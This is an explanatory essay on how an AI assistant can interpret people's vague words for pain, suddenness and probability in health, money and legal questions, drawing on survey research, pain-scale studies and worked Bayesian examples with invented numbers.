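# Interpreting people's vague intensity words in high-stakes AI advice

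## What an intensity word tells an assistant, and what it leaves out

People who ask an AI assistant for advice rarely give measurements. They write that a pain is "severe", that it came on "suddenly", or that they will "probably" need their savings soon. These are intensity words, which place something on a scale without giving a number. The quantity a word stands for is its magnitude, such as a degree of pain, the time from first twinge to worst pain, or a probability. People use the same word for quite different magnitudes, so an assistant has to estimate what a particular person means before it can recommend anything. A bad estimate can do harm when the question concerns health, money or physical safety.

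*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) includes two conversations that show how much a few words can change a chatbot's advice. Volunteers in the trial played patients and asked a chatbot what to do. Two of them consulted GPT-4o about a scenario in which the patient had a subarachnoid haemorrhage, life-threatening bleeding around the brain. Both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only the second said that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told the second volunteer to seek emergency care and the first to lie down in a dark room.

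This pair of exchanges is frightening, but it doesn't show why the advice differed. Chatbots usually pick their words partly at random, so the same message can bring different replies, and a single reply can't show how often the first message would have brought the right advice. The messages also differed in more than the onset. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* quotes the second volunteer as having "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", where the first wrote of a "terrible headache". Riddle (2026), in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, a report for the American broadcaster NPR, mentions the phrase about the worst headache but not the onset. Either phrase, both together, or chance could have changed the answer. Adam Mahdi, whose laboratory ran the trial, told Science News that the reason is unknown.

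The scenario sheet described the patient as a 20-year-old man "suddenly experiencing a really severe headache". The first volunteer told GPT-4o that the headache was severe but not that it was sudden, so GPT-4o did not misread "suddenly" either.

OpenAI told NPR that the trial used an older version of ChatGPT and that the company has since corrected some of the problems. A later model still handled missing facts poorly, though. Auger and Scott (2026), in *Medical errors in large language models revealed using 1,000 synthetic clinical transcripts*, generated simulated headache consultations and withheld up to 80% of the clinical facts. Given the full history, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 included the right diagnosis in its list 97.5% of the time. When asked whether to order a scan or another test, the model could also answer that it was inappropriate to decide. It did so 5.2% of the time with all the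 facts and only 13.8% of the time with 80% of them missing. Some of the haemorrhage transcripts omitted when the headache had begun, which determines whether the patient needs a lumbar puncture (a sample of spinal fluid), and GPT-5.2 answered yes or no anyway. The model was working from a fixed transcript, so the test measures whether it declines to decide and is weaker evidence of whether it would have asked for the missing facts in a live chat.

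### Why two people's words differ

Suppose two people have what a doctor would regard as the same headache, and one calls it "severe" and the other "quite bad". They may feel different things. In *Dissociation between individual differences in self-reported pain intensity*, Hoeppli, Nahman-Averbuch and colleagues (2022) applied 48 °C heat to 101 people and asked them to rate the pain from 0 to 10. The ratings ranged from 0.07 to 10 and averaged 3.92.

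That range could reflect differences in pain or in how people use the scale, and the team tried to tell which. People in the least sensitive group needed a bigger rise in temperature above 43 °C before they reported a change, which fits with their feeling less pain. The groups did not differ in anxiety or in how much they catastrophised about pain. Brain scans didn't help, because they picked up small differences in heat within one person but were unrelated to differences in reported pain between people. Hoeppli and colleagues conclude that the ratings reflect real differences in experience. That is probably right, but the temperature test also relies on people's own ratings, and someone who is slow to move up a scale would give similar results. Where people do feel differently, a word can describe the pain accurately and still mislead about its cause.

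Two people can also feel the same pain but draw the line for "severe" in different places. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) explains this with the word "heavy". In a model by Lassiter and Goodman, a thing counts as heavy when its weight exceeds some threshold, and the listener has to infer the threshold and the weight together. A "heavy backpack" suggests a lower weight if the speaker is a preschooler than if she is an Olympic athlete. "Severe" works in the same way. Someone who has had migraines for twenty years may reserve the word for attacks that most people have never had. Similarly, "bad" may mean bad compared with headaches in general or with the speaker's own headaches.

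Kindness can change the word a speaker picks even when the speaker knows the exact magnitude. In an experiment by Yoon and colleagues, which *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025) repeats with language models, speakers knew exactly how good a performance was, on a scale from 0 to 3 hearts, and picked a phrase to describe it. People who had to give bad news often picked "wasn't terrible" over "bad". *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) estimates the weight those speakers put on information relative to kindness at 0.37 when they were trying to be kind, and only 0.49 when they were told to be informative.

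People also choose intensity words to suit the listener, so their wording can change even when their thresholds for each word stay the same. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how people express certainty, speakers hedge more with a manager, a teacher or a parent, and use stronger words when they want to persuade. A patient who fears that nobody will take her seriously may write "unbearable", while one who hates making a fuss may write "a bit sore".

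People seem to give an AI less information about their symptoms than they give a doctor. Moritz Reis and colleagues asked 500 people to write symptom reports for what they believed was either a chatbot or a doctor. According to the University of Würzburg's *Medical Information Provided to AI Is Often Incomplete* (2026), the reports for the chatbot averaged 228.7 characters, compared with 255.6 for the doctor, and were less useful for judging urgency. The gap is small and concerns detail more than strength of wording. It also appeared among people who had the symptoms at the time.

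### A rule for reading the word

All this fits into one rule, which Scontras and colleagues give in a more general form:

P(magnitude | word, speaker) ∝ P(word | magnitude, speaker) × P(magnitude | situation)

The upright bar means "given" and the symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The probability of a magnitude after hearing the word is proportional to how often this speaker would use that word for that magnitude, multiplied by how common the magnitude is in situations like this one. Dividing each product by the total for all possible magnitudes makes the probabilities add up to 100%. The first factor includes the speaker's thresholds and choices about what to say. The second includes differences in what people feel, so "situation" has to include whatever the assistant knows about this person's body and history.

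This example applies the rule to the word "terrible", using invented numbers. A headache's felt pain is 4, 7 or 10 out of 10. The blunt speaker seldom says "terrible" unless the pain is extreme, while the dramatic speaker says it half the time even at 4.

| Felt pain | How common | Blunt speaker would say "terrible" | Dramatic speaker would say "terrible" | Reading for the blunt speaker | Reading for the dramatic speaker |
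|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60% | 2% | 50% | 8% | 48% |
| 7 | 30% | 20% | 80% | 39% | 38% |
| 10 | 10% | 80% | 90% | 53% | 14% |

For the blunt speaker, the bottom row comes from 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.08. The three products add up to 0.152, so the chance of a 10 is 0.08 / 0.152, or 53%. For the dramatic speaker, it is 0.09 / 0.63, or 14%. The same word is almost four times as likely to mean a 10 when the blunt speaker uses it.

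Usually the assistant does not know which sort of person is writing. If the two sorts are equally common, the right answer is 22%, lower than the simple average of 53% and 14% (about 33%). Dramatic people say "terrible" far more often, so the word itself is evidence (about four to one) that a dramatic person is writing. The listener in Lassiter and Goodman's model similarly infers a threshold and a weight at once.

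The rule also applies to what a speaker leaves out. Suppose that one headache in ten of a certain kind starts suddenly. If the speaker would mention a sudden start nine times in ten, then hearing nothing about it lowers the chance of one from 10% to about 1%. If the speaker would mention it only half the time, the chance falls to about 5%. Bean and colleagues read 30 of their conversations closely and found that 16 opened with only part of the information the model needed, so the lower rate of mention looks like the safer assumption. An assistant that takes "didn't mention it" to mean "didn't happen" is assuming that the patient is very thorough. Bean told NPR that doctors learn to ask about symptoms a patient might not have thought to mention.

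The second factor can also completely override a word's literal meaning. If a friend says she paid "a million dollars" for a coffee, the listener knows that no coffee costs that much, and concludes that the price was high and the friend is annoyed. Scontras and colleagues use this example to show how exaggeration can be a sensible way to talk. An assistant that applied the same reasoning to "the worst headache ever" could attribute the phrase to misery and recommend rest, because most headaches are harmless. It would be right nearly every time, but the exception could be someone with a haemorrhage.

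### Why the tail matters

In a simpler example, also with invented numbers, a saver writes that she will "probably" need her money soon. She asks about an account that pays £600 extra if she leaves the money alone but costs her £3,000 if she withdraws it early. The account is worth having only if the chance of needing the money is below one in six. "Probably" might mean 55% or 90% to her, but the advice is to stay out of the account either way. If she had written that she "probably won't" need the money, she might have meant a 5% or a 30% chance of needing it. The account is worth having at 5% but not at 30%, so the assistant would need to know which she meant.

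The saver does not know the true chance herself. *On the Optimality of Vagueness* (2020) notes that Lassiter and Goodman's work concentrates on speakers who know the exact magnitude, such as someone's height. With "probably", the assistant has to infer the saver's belief from the word and then judge how reliable that belief is.

The saver's expected gain falls in a straight line as the probability rises, so an assistant that is unsure what she means can use the average of the possible readings without making its advice worse. But in an emergency, most of the harm is at one end of the scale, and averaging the readings obscures it.

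The word "terrible" can change the advice even when it comes from the dramatic speaker with the headache. In a hypothetical case, only a headache at 10 out of 10 is dangerous, staying at home with it does 100 units of harm, and a needless trip to hospital does 15. Before the person wrote anything, the chance of a 10 was 10%, so staying at home had the lower expected harm, at 10 against 13.5 (90% of 15). After the person writes "terrible", the chance rises to 14.3%. Staying at home then has an expected harm of 14.3 and going to hospital 12.9 (85.7% of 15), so going is slightly better. The average of the possible readings is a pain of 6 out of 10, which on its own would suggest rest and a painkiller.

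This does not justify sending everyone to hospital. Bean and colleagues want researchers to watch for cautious chatbots that overload health services with needless visits, and the calculation should include the harm of those visits. If that harm is raised from 15 to 20 per visit, the dramatic speaker should stay at home, while the blunt one should still go. But this result is fragile. If the dramatic speaker says "terrible" for a pain of 4 three times in ten instead of five, the chance that their pain is a 10 rises to about 18%, and both speakers should go.

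## How widely people differ over "likely" and other probability words

The habits of the blunt and dramatic speakers in the headache example were made up, but real figures exist for probability words such as "likely" and "possible", because psychologists have been asking people what they mean by them for more than half a century. An assistant that knows nothing about the person writing can start from those figures. It needs both the word's usual meaning and its spread of meanings, which is the distribution of magnitudes that a population of speakers attaches to it.

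Probability is easier to compare between people than pain. Everybody understands 0% and 100% in much the same way, but nobody can check that two people have the same "worst pain imaginable" in mind. Researchers can also show two people exactly the same probability with a partly yellow wheel and a pointer that stops at random. People judge such chances accurately, so if the wheel is 70% yellow and one person calls yellow "likely" while another calls it "very likely", they are describing the same perceived chance in different words.

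### What one word means to one person

Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (1986), in *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms*, showed people two of these wheels at a time, together with a word such as "doubtful" or "probable". People said which wheel the word described better, and by how much. From the answers, the team worked out a membership function for each person and word, a curve showing how well the word fits each possible probability, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). The curves predicted the same people's judgments in a second task, where they saw one probability and said which of two words described it better. Differences between people were "large but stable".

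Here are two invented membership functions for "likely":

| Chance of the event | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well "likely" fits, for Anna | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| How well "likely" fits, for Ben | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |

A weighted average turns each curve into a single number:

typical meaning = sum of (chance × fit) / sum of fits

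For Anna this gives 1.96 / 2.7, or 73%, and for Ben 2.92 / 3.4, or 86%. Both think the word fits an 80% chance fairly well, so a conversation about an 80% chance would not reveal the difference.

Real curves differ in shape as well as position. *A review of human linguistic probability processing* (Wallsten and Budescu, 1995) describes an experiment in which 67% of the curves for "unlikely" rose and then fell. Another 25% only fell, meaning that the word fitted better the closer the probability came to zero. Someone whose curve only fell might call a one-in-a-thousand chance "unlikely", while someone whose curve rose first would probably want a stronger word.

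Rapoport, Wallsten and Cox (1987), in *Direct and Indirect Scaling of Membership Functions of Probability Phrases*, repeated the measurement with 20 graduate students in two sessions, usually a day or two apart. Each student's curves changed little between sessions, though the short gap makes this a limited test of stability. Adding "very" generally made a word stronger, but "rather" had no consistent effect, so an assistant can't assume that "rather likely" is weaker than "likely".

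Each person also uses these words vaguely. When people gave the lowest and highest probabilities a phrase could mean, the typical range was about 10 percentage points wide for "almost certain" and more than 50 for "possible". A person who says "possible" may have nothing more exact in mind, and no amount of data about that person will make the word precise.

A membership function is close to, but not the same as, the first factor in the rule for reading a word, which is the probability that a speaker uses the word for a given magnitude. For Ben, "likely" fits a 90% chance well, yet he may prefer to say "almost certain" at 90%. Wallsten and Budescu report an experiment by Fillenbaum and colleagues in which offering people extra phrases such as "very likely" left their membership functions for "likely" unchanged, but made them less inclined to pick "likely" as the best description of some events.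 To predict what someone will say, an assistant would need to know which other words that person might have used.

### The spread across a population

In 1951 the CIA's Office of National Estimates wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia within the year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped run the office, took this to mean about 65%. When he asked the members of the Board of National Estimates what they thought, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, as *Words of estimative probability* recounts.

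Much larger surveys have since found similarly wide differences. Mauboussin and Mauboussin (2018), in *If You Say Something Is "Likely," How Likely Do People Think It Is?*, surveyed about 1,700 people on the probabilities they attach to various phrases. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 55% to 90% for "likely", from 20% to 80% for "real possibility", and from 90% to 100% even for "always". Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz (1989), in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, found that students placed "likely" anywhere from 50% to 95%.

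Individuals differ much more than group averages do in how they interpret probability words. *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990) collected the average meanings of 52 expressions from 20 studies of students, doctors, science writers and others. For most expressions, the averages varied only modestly from study to study. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies in which members of the public judged health information. The table gives some of its results. Some words have no range because only four of the studies reported the range of individual answers.

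| Word | Average across studies | Lowest and highest study averages | Lowest and highest individual answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 84% | 75% and 93% | 20% and 100% |
| Likely | 72% | 66% and 94% | – |
| Probable | 70% | 66% and 74% | 20% and 100% |
| Common | 59% | 34% and 71% | 10% and 100% |
| Possible | 43% | 37% and 62% | – |
| Unlikely | 18% | 13% and 27% | 0% and 85% |
| Rare | 10% | 7% and 21% | 0% and 80% |

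The last column makes the disagreement look worse than it is, because a single odd answer can set the end of a range, and some odd answers are slips. For *CAPphrase*, a 2026 dataset with answers from more than 5,000 people, Kucharski dropped the most extreme figures for each phrase because people can misread "highly unlikely" as "highly likely". Some people also find percentages hard to use, which adds variation unrelated to the word. The wheels avoid this problem because nobody has to name a number. Different people's answers for "common" and "rare" overlap, but this doesn't show that any one person puts the two words in the wrong order. Andreadis and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that there is no assurance that patients will see a "common" outcome as more likely than a "rare" one.

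For a few phrases, the average answer is misleading. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), summarizing earlier research, reports that some people place "possible" near 0% and others near 50%. Similarly, in *probability phrases*, a re-analysis of Kucharski's data, most people read "realistic possibility" as about 60%, but a sizeable minority put it below 30%, apparently hearing "only a realistic possibility". The middle half of the answers covered 35 percentage points, by far the widest spread of the 19 phrases. "May happen", "might happen" and "could happen" all had a median of 40% and a wide, flat spread, so a listener learns little more from them than that the event is neither impossible nor certain.

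### From the spread to a first estimate

University of Virginia School of Law's *What's a "likely" legal outcome?* describes a lawyer who thinks her client has about a two-thirds chance of winning a lawsuit. Following normal practice, she tells the client, "You'll likely win." Suppose the client repeats this to an AI assistant that has no information about how the lawyer uses "likely," and asks whether to accept a settlement.

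Suppose the client would get £60,000 by winning and nothing by losing, and the other side offers £40,000 to settle. Ignoring legal costs, going to court is better on average if the chance of winning is above two-thirds. As a rough version of the survey results, suppose a quarter of lawyers who say "likely" mean 60%, half mean 72% and a quarter mean 85%. The average is 72%, which makes the case worth about £43,000, so refusing the offer is slightly better. But if this lawyer means 60%, the case is worth only £36,000 and accepting is better. The lawyer in the example meant two-thirds, at which the two choices are worth the same on average.

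If the offer were £30,000, going to court would be better on every one of these readings, so the lawyer's exact meaning would matter as little as the saver's "probably" did. The assistant can see this only if it keeps the whole range of readings. Researchers have run into the same problem. *Words or Numbers?* (2025) compares decisions by people who read a phrase with decisions by people who read a number. An earlier experiment had set the number at the median of its readers' translations of the phrase. *Words or Numbers?* found that readers varied too much for one median to represent them, so it concentrates on people whose own reading of the phrase agreed with the number.

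The assistant should keep two readings of "possible" in mind. A user who writes "it's possible I took my tablets twice" may mean a remote chance, mentioned for completeness, or a roughly even one. If a double dose of the drug is dangerous, the assistant should base its advice on the second reading unless it can rule that reading out.

Some of the spread comes from lasting differences between people, so an assistant can narrow its estimate by learning about the person. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that several reviews have found people fairly consistent in how they interpret these words. For example, one person may regularly take "likely" to mean at least a 50% chance, and another at least 75%. *How probable is probably?* (Smits and Hoorens, 2005) likewise describes the variation within a person as substantially smaller than the variation between people,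 although still considerable. Some of the variation within a person comes from the event that the word describes.

### How the event changes the word

Wallsten and Budescu describe an experiment in which weather forecasters read the word "chance" in medical sentences. They took it to mean 39% on average when the sentence concerned the chance that an ankle twisted in a football match was sprained rather than broken. When the sentence concerned life-threatening effects from a flu jab, they took it to mean 18%. Sprains are common and deaths from flu jabs are very rare, and the forecasters let this knowledge into their reading of the word. (Language models' prior beliefs also distort their readings, according to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*)

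The forecasters' 39% already takes into account how common sprains are. An assistant that follows the rule for reading a word could take that figure from a survey and then raise it because sprains are common, which would count their frequency twice. Surveys that give the phrase on its own reduce this problem, but people may still imagine an event when they answer.

Evidence is mixed on whether the severity of an outcome changes how people read probability words. Weber and Hilton found that people read a phrase as a higher probability when the event was more severe. But, as they pointed out, severe illnesses are usually rarer than mild ones, so the effects of severity and rarity are hard to separate. Sutherland and colleagues found that cancer patients read phrases about side effects similarly whether the side effect was illness or death. In the pooled results of Andreadis and colleagues,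 people read "rare" as a lower probability for a severe event (10%) than for a mild one (14%). An assistant therefore has no good reason to apply a standard correction for severity.

People also interpret the same word more optimistically when it concerns themselves. Smits and Hoorens gave 328 psychology students statements about good and bad events, once about their own future and once about that of another student of the same age and sex. The students assumed higher chances of good events and lower chances of bad ones when the statements were about themselves, but the average difference was only 1.4 percentage points, rising to 2.1 for events that people can control. This is much smaller than the 35-point gap between two people who read "likely" as 55% and 90%.

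Beyth-Marom, studying political forecasters, and Brun and Teigen, studying students, found that people disagreed more about the meaning of most probability phrases when the phrases appeared in a specific context than when they appeared alone. This is probably because people bring different beliefs about the event being described. A survey that presents the words alone therefore probably understates how much people will differ in real conversations with an assistant.

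### Why speakers don't add a number

Brun and Teigen also asked doctors to give, for each of 14 phrases, a range that they expected to contain 90% of other doctors' readings. On average, the ranges contained less than 65% of them. In a similar exercise by Amer, Hackenbrack and Nelson, auditors' 90% ranges for 23 phrases contained only 56% of the answers.

People who think a word is clear have no reason to explain it. In a survey of 442 students that Wallsten and Budescu describe, 65% preferred to express uncertainty to others in words, while 70% preferred to receive numbers. An assistant should expect most users to write "probably" without adding a number, even when they could have given one.

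### Standard dictionaries

To fix the meanings of probability words, many organisations have published dictionaries that give each word a range of probabilities. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022) sets out those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), NATO and the European Food Safety Authority. The US National Weather Service has one for rain forecasts, and the European Commission has one for the side effects listed in medicine leaflets. The last column of the table below repeats the averages from Andreadis and colleagues.

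| Word | Dictionary | Official meaning | Average reading by the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | National Weather Service | 60% or 70% | 72% |
| Likely | NATO | 60–90% | 72% |
| Likely | European Food Safety Authority | 66–90% | 72% |
| Likely | IPCC | 66–100% | 72% |
| Common | European Commission | 1–10% | 59% |
| Rare | European Commission | 0.01–0.1% | 10% |

Official definitions of "likely" differ, but all of them are close to what the public takes the word to mean. The European Commission's definitions of words for side-effect frequency are far from public usage, and the average leaflet reader takes a "rare" side effect to be at least a hundred times more frequent than the Commission intends. A patient who tells an assistant that a side effect is "common" may be quoting the leaflet, where the word can mean 2%, or using the word in its ordinary sense. The assistant needs to work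 out which before it uses any number.

Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested how well an official table defining probability words works when readers can consult it. They gave 924 people, just over half of them in Australia, eight sentences from US intelligence reports. Each sentence contained "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". One group saw only the words. The second could click on a link to the table, and the third could hover over the word to see its range. The fourth saw the range in brackets beside the word, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". Everyone gave the lowest, best and highest probability they thought the reports' writers had in mind.

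The researchers measured how far each person's range overlapped with the official one. If the official range is 5–20% and the reader gives 1–15%, the two share 10 percentage points (5 to 15) and together cover 19 (1 to 20), so the overlap is 10 / 19, or 53%. The average overlap was 32% with no dictionary and 66% with the range in brackets. The link and the hover box helped much less, and only the brackets made a clear difference. This may be partly because people don't look things up. Budescu and colleagues found in an earlier study of IPCC reports that readers who could click through to the table did so only one time in eight.

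The 66% is harder to interpret. These readers had the official range printed in front of them and still matched only two-thirds of it on average, which suggests that they kept relying partly on their own sense of the word. But readers also lose points for giving a range narrower than the official one. A reader who gives 45–55% for a phrase with an official range of 40–60% has understood it, but scores only 50%. Mandel and Irwin re-analysed the data with a measure that avoids this, and agreement rose in every group but was still highest with the brackets.

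These experiments concern an organisation writing to the public, but when someone asks an AI assistant for advice, the assistant has to interpret what a member of the public wrote. A man who tells an assistant that he will "likely" lose his job has never agreed to NATO's 60–90%, and showing him the table afterwards can't change what he meant. The evidence from Wintle and colleagues suggests that an assistant should put ranges in brackets in its own replies, but this does little to help it interpret the man's message.

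Even training may not be enough to make people apply official meanings consistently. The forecasters who read "chance" as 39% and 18% came from a profession that officially defines the word as 30% to 50% in rain forecasts, but outside weather forecasting they read it as other people did. An assistant should use an official range only when the word comes from a document that follows those official definitions. Another approach is to translate between two people's personal lexicons, meaning the words each person uses and the magnitudes they mean by them, but that requires data about both people.

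Dictionaries based on what the public already takes the words to mean are more useful for a first estimate. Wintle and colleagues built one by asking 809 people what seven phrases meant to them personally. They turned each person's lowest, best and highest figures for a phrase into a triangular membership function and averaged the triangles. The boundary between "unlikely" and "very unlikely", for example, is the number equally likely to belong to either.

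Rapoport and colleagues argued that averaging different people's membership functions is meaningless. They have a point if the average is meant to represent a person, because when people split on a word's meaning, the average curve could describe nobody. The average is still useful as a description of a population. It is safer, though, to keep all 809 triangles and treat a new speaker as equally likely to resemble any of them, which gives the same average and preserves any clusters.

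### Reading a word and choosing one

Nearly all these figures come from people who read a word and gave its meaning. An assistant must instead work out which probability led a user to choose a word. This difference would matter little if people chose words exactly as they read them. Reagan and colleagues tested both directions by asking people which numbers suit each phrase and which phrases suit each multiple of 5% from 5% to 95%, and the results were highly consistent. But judging which phrases are suitable differs from choosing one in the middle of a conversation.

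Wallsten and Budescu report two studies in which one person described a probability in words and another interpreted the description. In both, the recipients generally placed the phrase closer to 50% than the speaker had meant. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes the same pattern among readers of the IPCC's words, who put high probabilities too low and low ones too high. Readers may sensibly hedge towards the middle when they are unsure what a word means. If so, an assistant that relies on readers' averages will tend to underestimate the probability a speaker means by "likely" and overestimate the one meant by "unlikely". Nobody seems to have measured how large this error is when people describe their own lives.

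Tact can add to the error when a user passes on someone else's words. Teigen cites research in which doctors call a tumour "possibly" malignant when they think it probably is. Patients often recognise the understatement, but an assistant that sees only the word in a patient's message could miss it.

People may also be less consistent when they choose probability words than when they read them. Budescu, Weinberg and Wallsten showed 20 people wheels with 11 different probabilities, several times each, and let them describe the chances in their own words. The participants used 111 different phrases. In about half of the cases, the probabilities that one person described with a phrase varied more than the probabilities that different people described with it. The reading studies mostly find the reverse. The comparison is probably rough, because there were so many phrases and so few people, but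 this task is the closest to what an assistant's users do.

The surveys can mislead when a user is talking about amounts. Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre (2022), in *What is a "likely" amount?*, found that people call the most typical value "likely" even when its probability is low. A builder who says that a new kitchen will "likely" cost £12,000 may mean that £12,000 is the most usual price, without believing that it has a 72% chance of being right. People who were shown how long a set of batteries had lasted used "it is possible" for durations near the top of the range, which only 5% to 10% of batteries reached. An assistant helping with a budget should take the builder's "likely" as the middle of the range of prices, and his "possible" as a price near the top.

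The gap between readers and speakers matters less when even a small risk is enough to decide the advice. Suppose a woman asks about a medicine that can seriously harm a fetus, and writes that she is "unlikely" to be pregnant. Readers would take this to mean about 18%. She may mean 5%, but either figure is high enough to justify a pregnancy test before she takes the first tablet.

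## Reading "severe" and "sudden" in accounts of symptoms

A patient who calls a symptom "severe" is describing an experience that only they have, and no blood test or scan can confirm it. Unlike a probability word, "severe" also has no shared scale. "Sudden" describes how long a symptom took to reach its worst. A patient can often give that time in seconds or minutes, and someone else may have witnessed the onset. An assistant therefore gains more from finding out how quickly the symptom peaked than from trying to turn "severe" into an exact amount of pain.

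### What patients mean by "severe"

Hospitals mostly measure pain by asking patients about it. On a verbal rating scale, patients choose from a few words in order, such as "no pain", "mild", "moderate", "severe" and "very severe". On a numerical rating scale, they give a number from 0 (no pain) to 10 (usually "the worst pain imaginable"). Staff often convert the words to numbers as well, counting "mild" as 1, "moderate" as 2 and so on, which treats the steps between the words as equal.

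Bosdet, Herron and Williams (2021), in *Exploration of Hospital Inpatients' Use of the Verbal Rating Scale of Pain*, tested this assumption in a London hospital where nurses asked for a verbal rating about every four hours. They interviewed 45 patients and asked them to place the words along a line. The 21 who placed all five put "mild" at 12 out of 100 on average, "moderate" at 33, "severe" at 64 and "very severe" at 85. The step from "moderate" to "severe" was the largest, so a patient whose rating rises by that step may have got much worse.

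The patients also disagreed about where each word belongs. Judging by the standard deviation, about two-thirds of them would have put "severe" between 49 and 79 on the line. If one patient's mark for "severe" and another's for "very severe" were picked at random, the mark for "severe" would be higher about one time in seven. These are rough figures from a small group, but they suggest that a patient who uses a stronger word than another patient isn't necessarily in more pain.

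The interviews help explain the disagreement. Of the 45 patients, 34 described severity by what the pain stopped them doing. For one of them, mild pain allowed a normal conversation, moderate pain meant losing bits of it, and severe pain made conversation impossible. Seventeen compared the pain with others they had known, such as kidney stones. One patient added up all their pains, so sore joints and a cramping bowel together got a higher rating than either alone. Another ranked one pain above a sharper one because it never let up.

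Many patients also used "severe" to ask for painkillers. They understood a nurse's question about pain as a question about painkillers, and one explained that severe pain is when you ring the call bell. "Severe" could therefore mean "I can't talk", "this is nearly as bad as my kidney stones" or "please give me something for it". These may call for different advice, but an assistant can't tell them apart from the word alone.

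### Swapping the word for a number

Asking for a number doesn't fully resolve the vagueness, because studies place the boundaries between mild, moderate and severe pain at different points on the 0 to 10 scale, depending on the patients and the method. The table draws on a review of pain after surgery, *Utility of unidimensional and functional pain assessment tools in adult postoperative patients*; a study of chronic pain, *Influence of the Cognitive and Emotional Status of Patients with Chronic Pain*; a review of cancer pain, *Cancer Pain Assessment and Classification*; and a study of burn survivors, *Numerical Cut Points for Mild, Moderate and Severe Pain*, which quotes earlier results from a single hospital.

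| Type of pain | "Moderate" starts at | "Severe" starts at |
|---|---|---|
| After surgery | 3 or 4 | – |
| Chronic | 4 or 5 | 7 or 8 |
| Cancer | 5 | 7 |
| Burns | 3 | 6 |

A 6 is therefore "severe" for someone with burns and "moderate" for someone with cancer. Even for a single condition, an assistant shouldn't use the table to convert a patient's words into numbers, because the boundaries often aren't based on the words patients choose. *Numerical Cut Points for Mild, Moderate and Severe Pain*, for example, looks for the boundaries that best separate patients by how much pain interferes with their lives. That may be a sensible way to define severe pain, but it doesn't show what number a patient means by "severe".

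Words for relief are just as imprecise. *Utility of unidimensional and functional pain assessment tools in adult postoperative patients* describes a study by Sloman and colleagues in which patients rated their pain before and after treatment, then put the relief into words. Ratings fell by an average of 35% among patients who called their relief "minimal", 67% among those who called it "moderate", and 70% among those who called it "much". Someone who tells an assistant that a tablet "barely helped" may have a third less pain than before, and there may be no real difference between a tablet that helped "moderately" and one that helped "a lot".

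Even when patients give the number themselves, it can hide large differences. Bjørnholdt and Andersen (2024), in *Measurement of acute postoperative pain intensity in orthopedic trials*, interviewed ten Danish patients on the day of their operations. Two patients rated their pain at 5, but one could easily accept the pain, move about and perhaps sleep, while the other could do none of these. Another patient rated her pain at 3, but had none at rest and a 7 when she moved, so her rating meant little to anyone who didn't know whether she was resting or moving.

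Part of the trouble is that patients differ in what they count as the top of a pain scale. A woman who has had kidney stones may save her 10 for them and give a 5 to something that another patient would call an 8. One person's ratings of the same pain can also be inconsistent. Prkachin and Hammal (2021), in *Computer Mediated Automatic Detection of Pain-Related Behavior*, describe one of their own experiments, in which volunteers rated the pain of intense cold by marking a line. Some marked the end labeled "worst pain imaginable", but when they later chose a word for the pain at its maximum, they often picked one that implied much less. Their memory of the pain may have faded by then, or they may never have meant quite what the label said.

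Numbers can track one person's pain through the day, although a fall from 8 to 4 doesn't necessarily mean that the pain has halved. Some number questions are also easier to understand than lists of words. Gater, Abetz-Webb and colleagues (2011), in *Pain in castration-resistant prostate cancer with bone metastases*, interviewed 17 men whose cancer had spread to their bones. Some struggled with a verbal scale that ran from "mild" through "discomforting", "distressing" and "horrible" to "excruciating". The men understood a 0 to 10 question about their worst pain in the last 24 hours and interpreted it consistently, but a question about average pain caused some confusion. An assistant that asks for a number should therefore say which pain and which period it means, though two people who both answer 7 may still be in different amounts of pain.

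### Bartoshuk's argument about comparing people

Linda Bartoshuk, a psychologist who studies taste, has explained why such ratings fail when researchers use them to compare people. People apply a label such as "very strong" relative to the range of sensations they have known, so it means a more intense sensation when used by someone whose range goes higher. Her best-known example is "supertasters", who taste certain bitter substances far more intensely than other people do. When supertasters and other people rate tastes from "weak" to "very strong", each group fits the labels to its own experience, so the difference between the groups shrinks or disappears in the ratings. The labels still work for comparing one person's own sensations, such as which of two drinks tastes more bitter.

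Bartoshuk proposed comparing people by using a second sense as a reference. Everyone rates the bitterness of a taste and, say, the loudness of a tone on the same scale. Researchers choose tones because they have no reason to think that supertasters hear differently from anyone else. If supertasters match the bitter taste to a louder tone than other people do, the taste is probably more intense for them. This method is called cross-modal comparison.

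In an invented example, Carla and Dan both rate their headaches at 8 on a scale where 10 is the strongest sensation of any kind. Carla also rates a car horn at 8, but Dan rates the same horn at 4.

pain compared with the horn = rating of the pain / rating of the horn

Dividing each person's headache rating by their horn rating gives 8 / 8 = 1 for Carla and 8 / 4 = 2 for Dan. If the horn sounds equally loud to both of them and an 8 means twice as much as a 4, Dan's headache is twice as intense as Carla's, even though both rated their headaches 8.

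A comparison like this would have helped Hoeppli and colleagues, whose volunteers rated the same heat so differently. If the volunteers who gave high pain ratings had also rated ordinary sounds high, the way they used the scale would have been a likely explanation.

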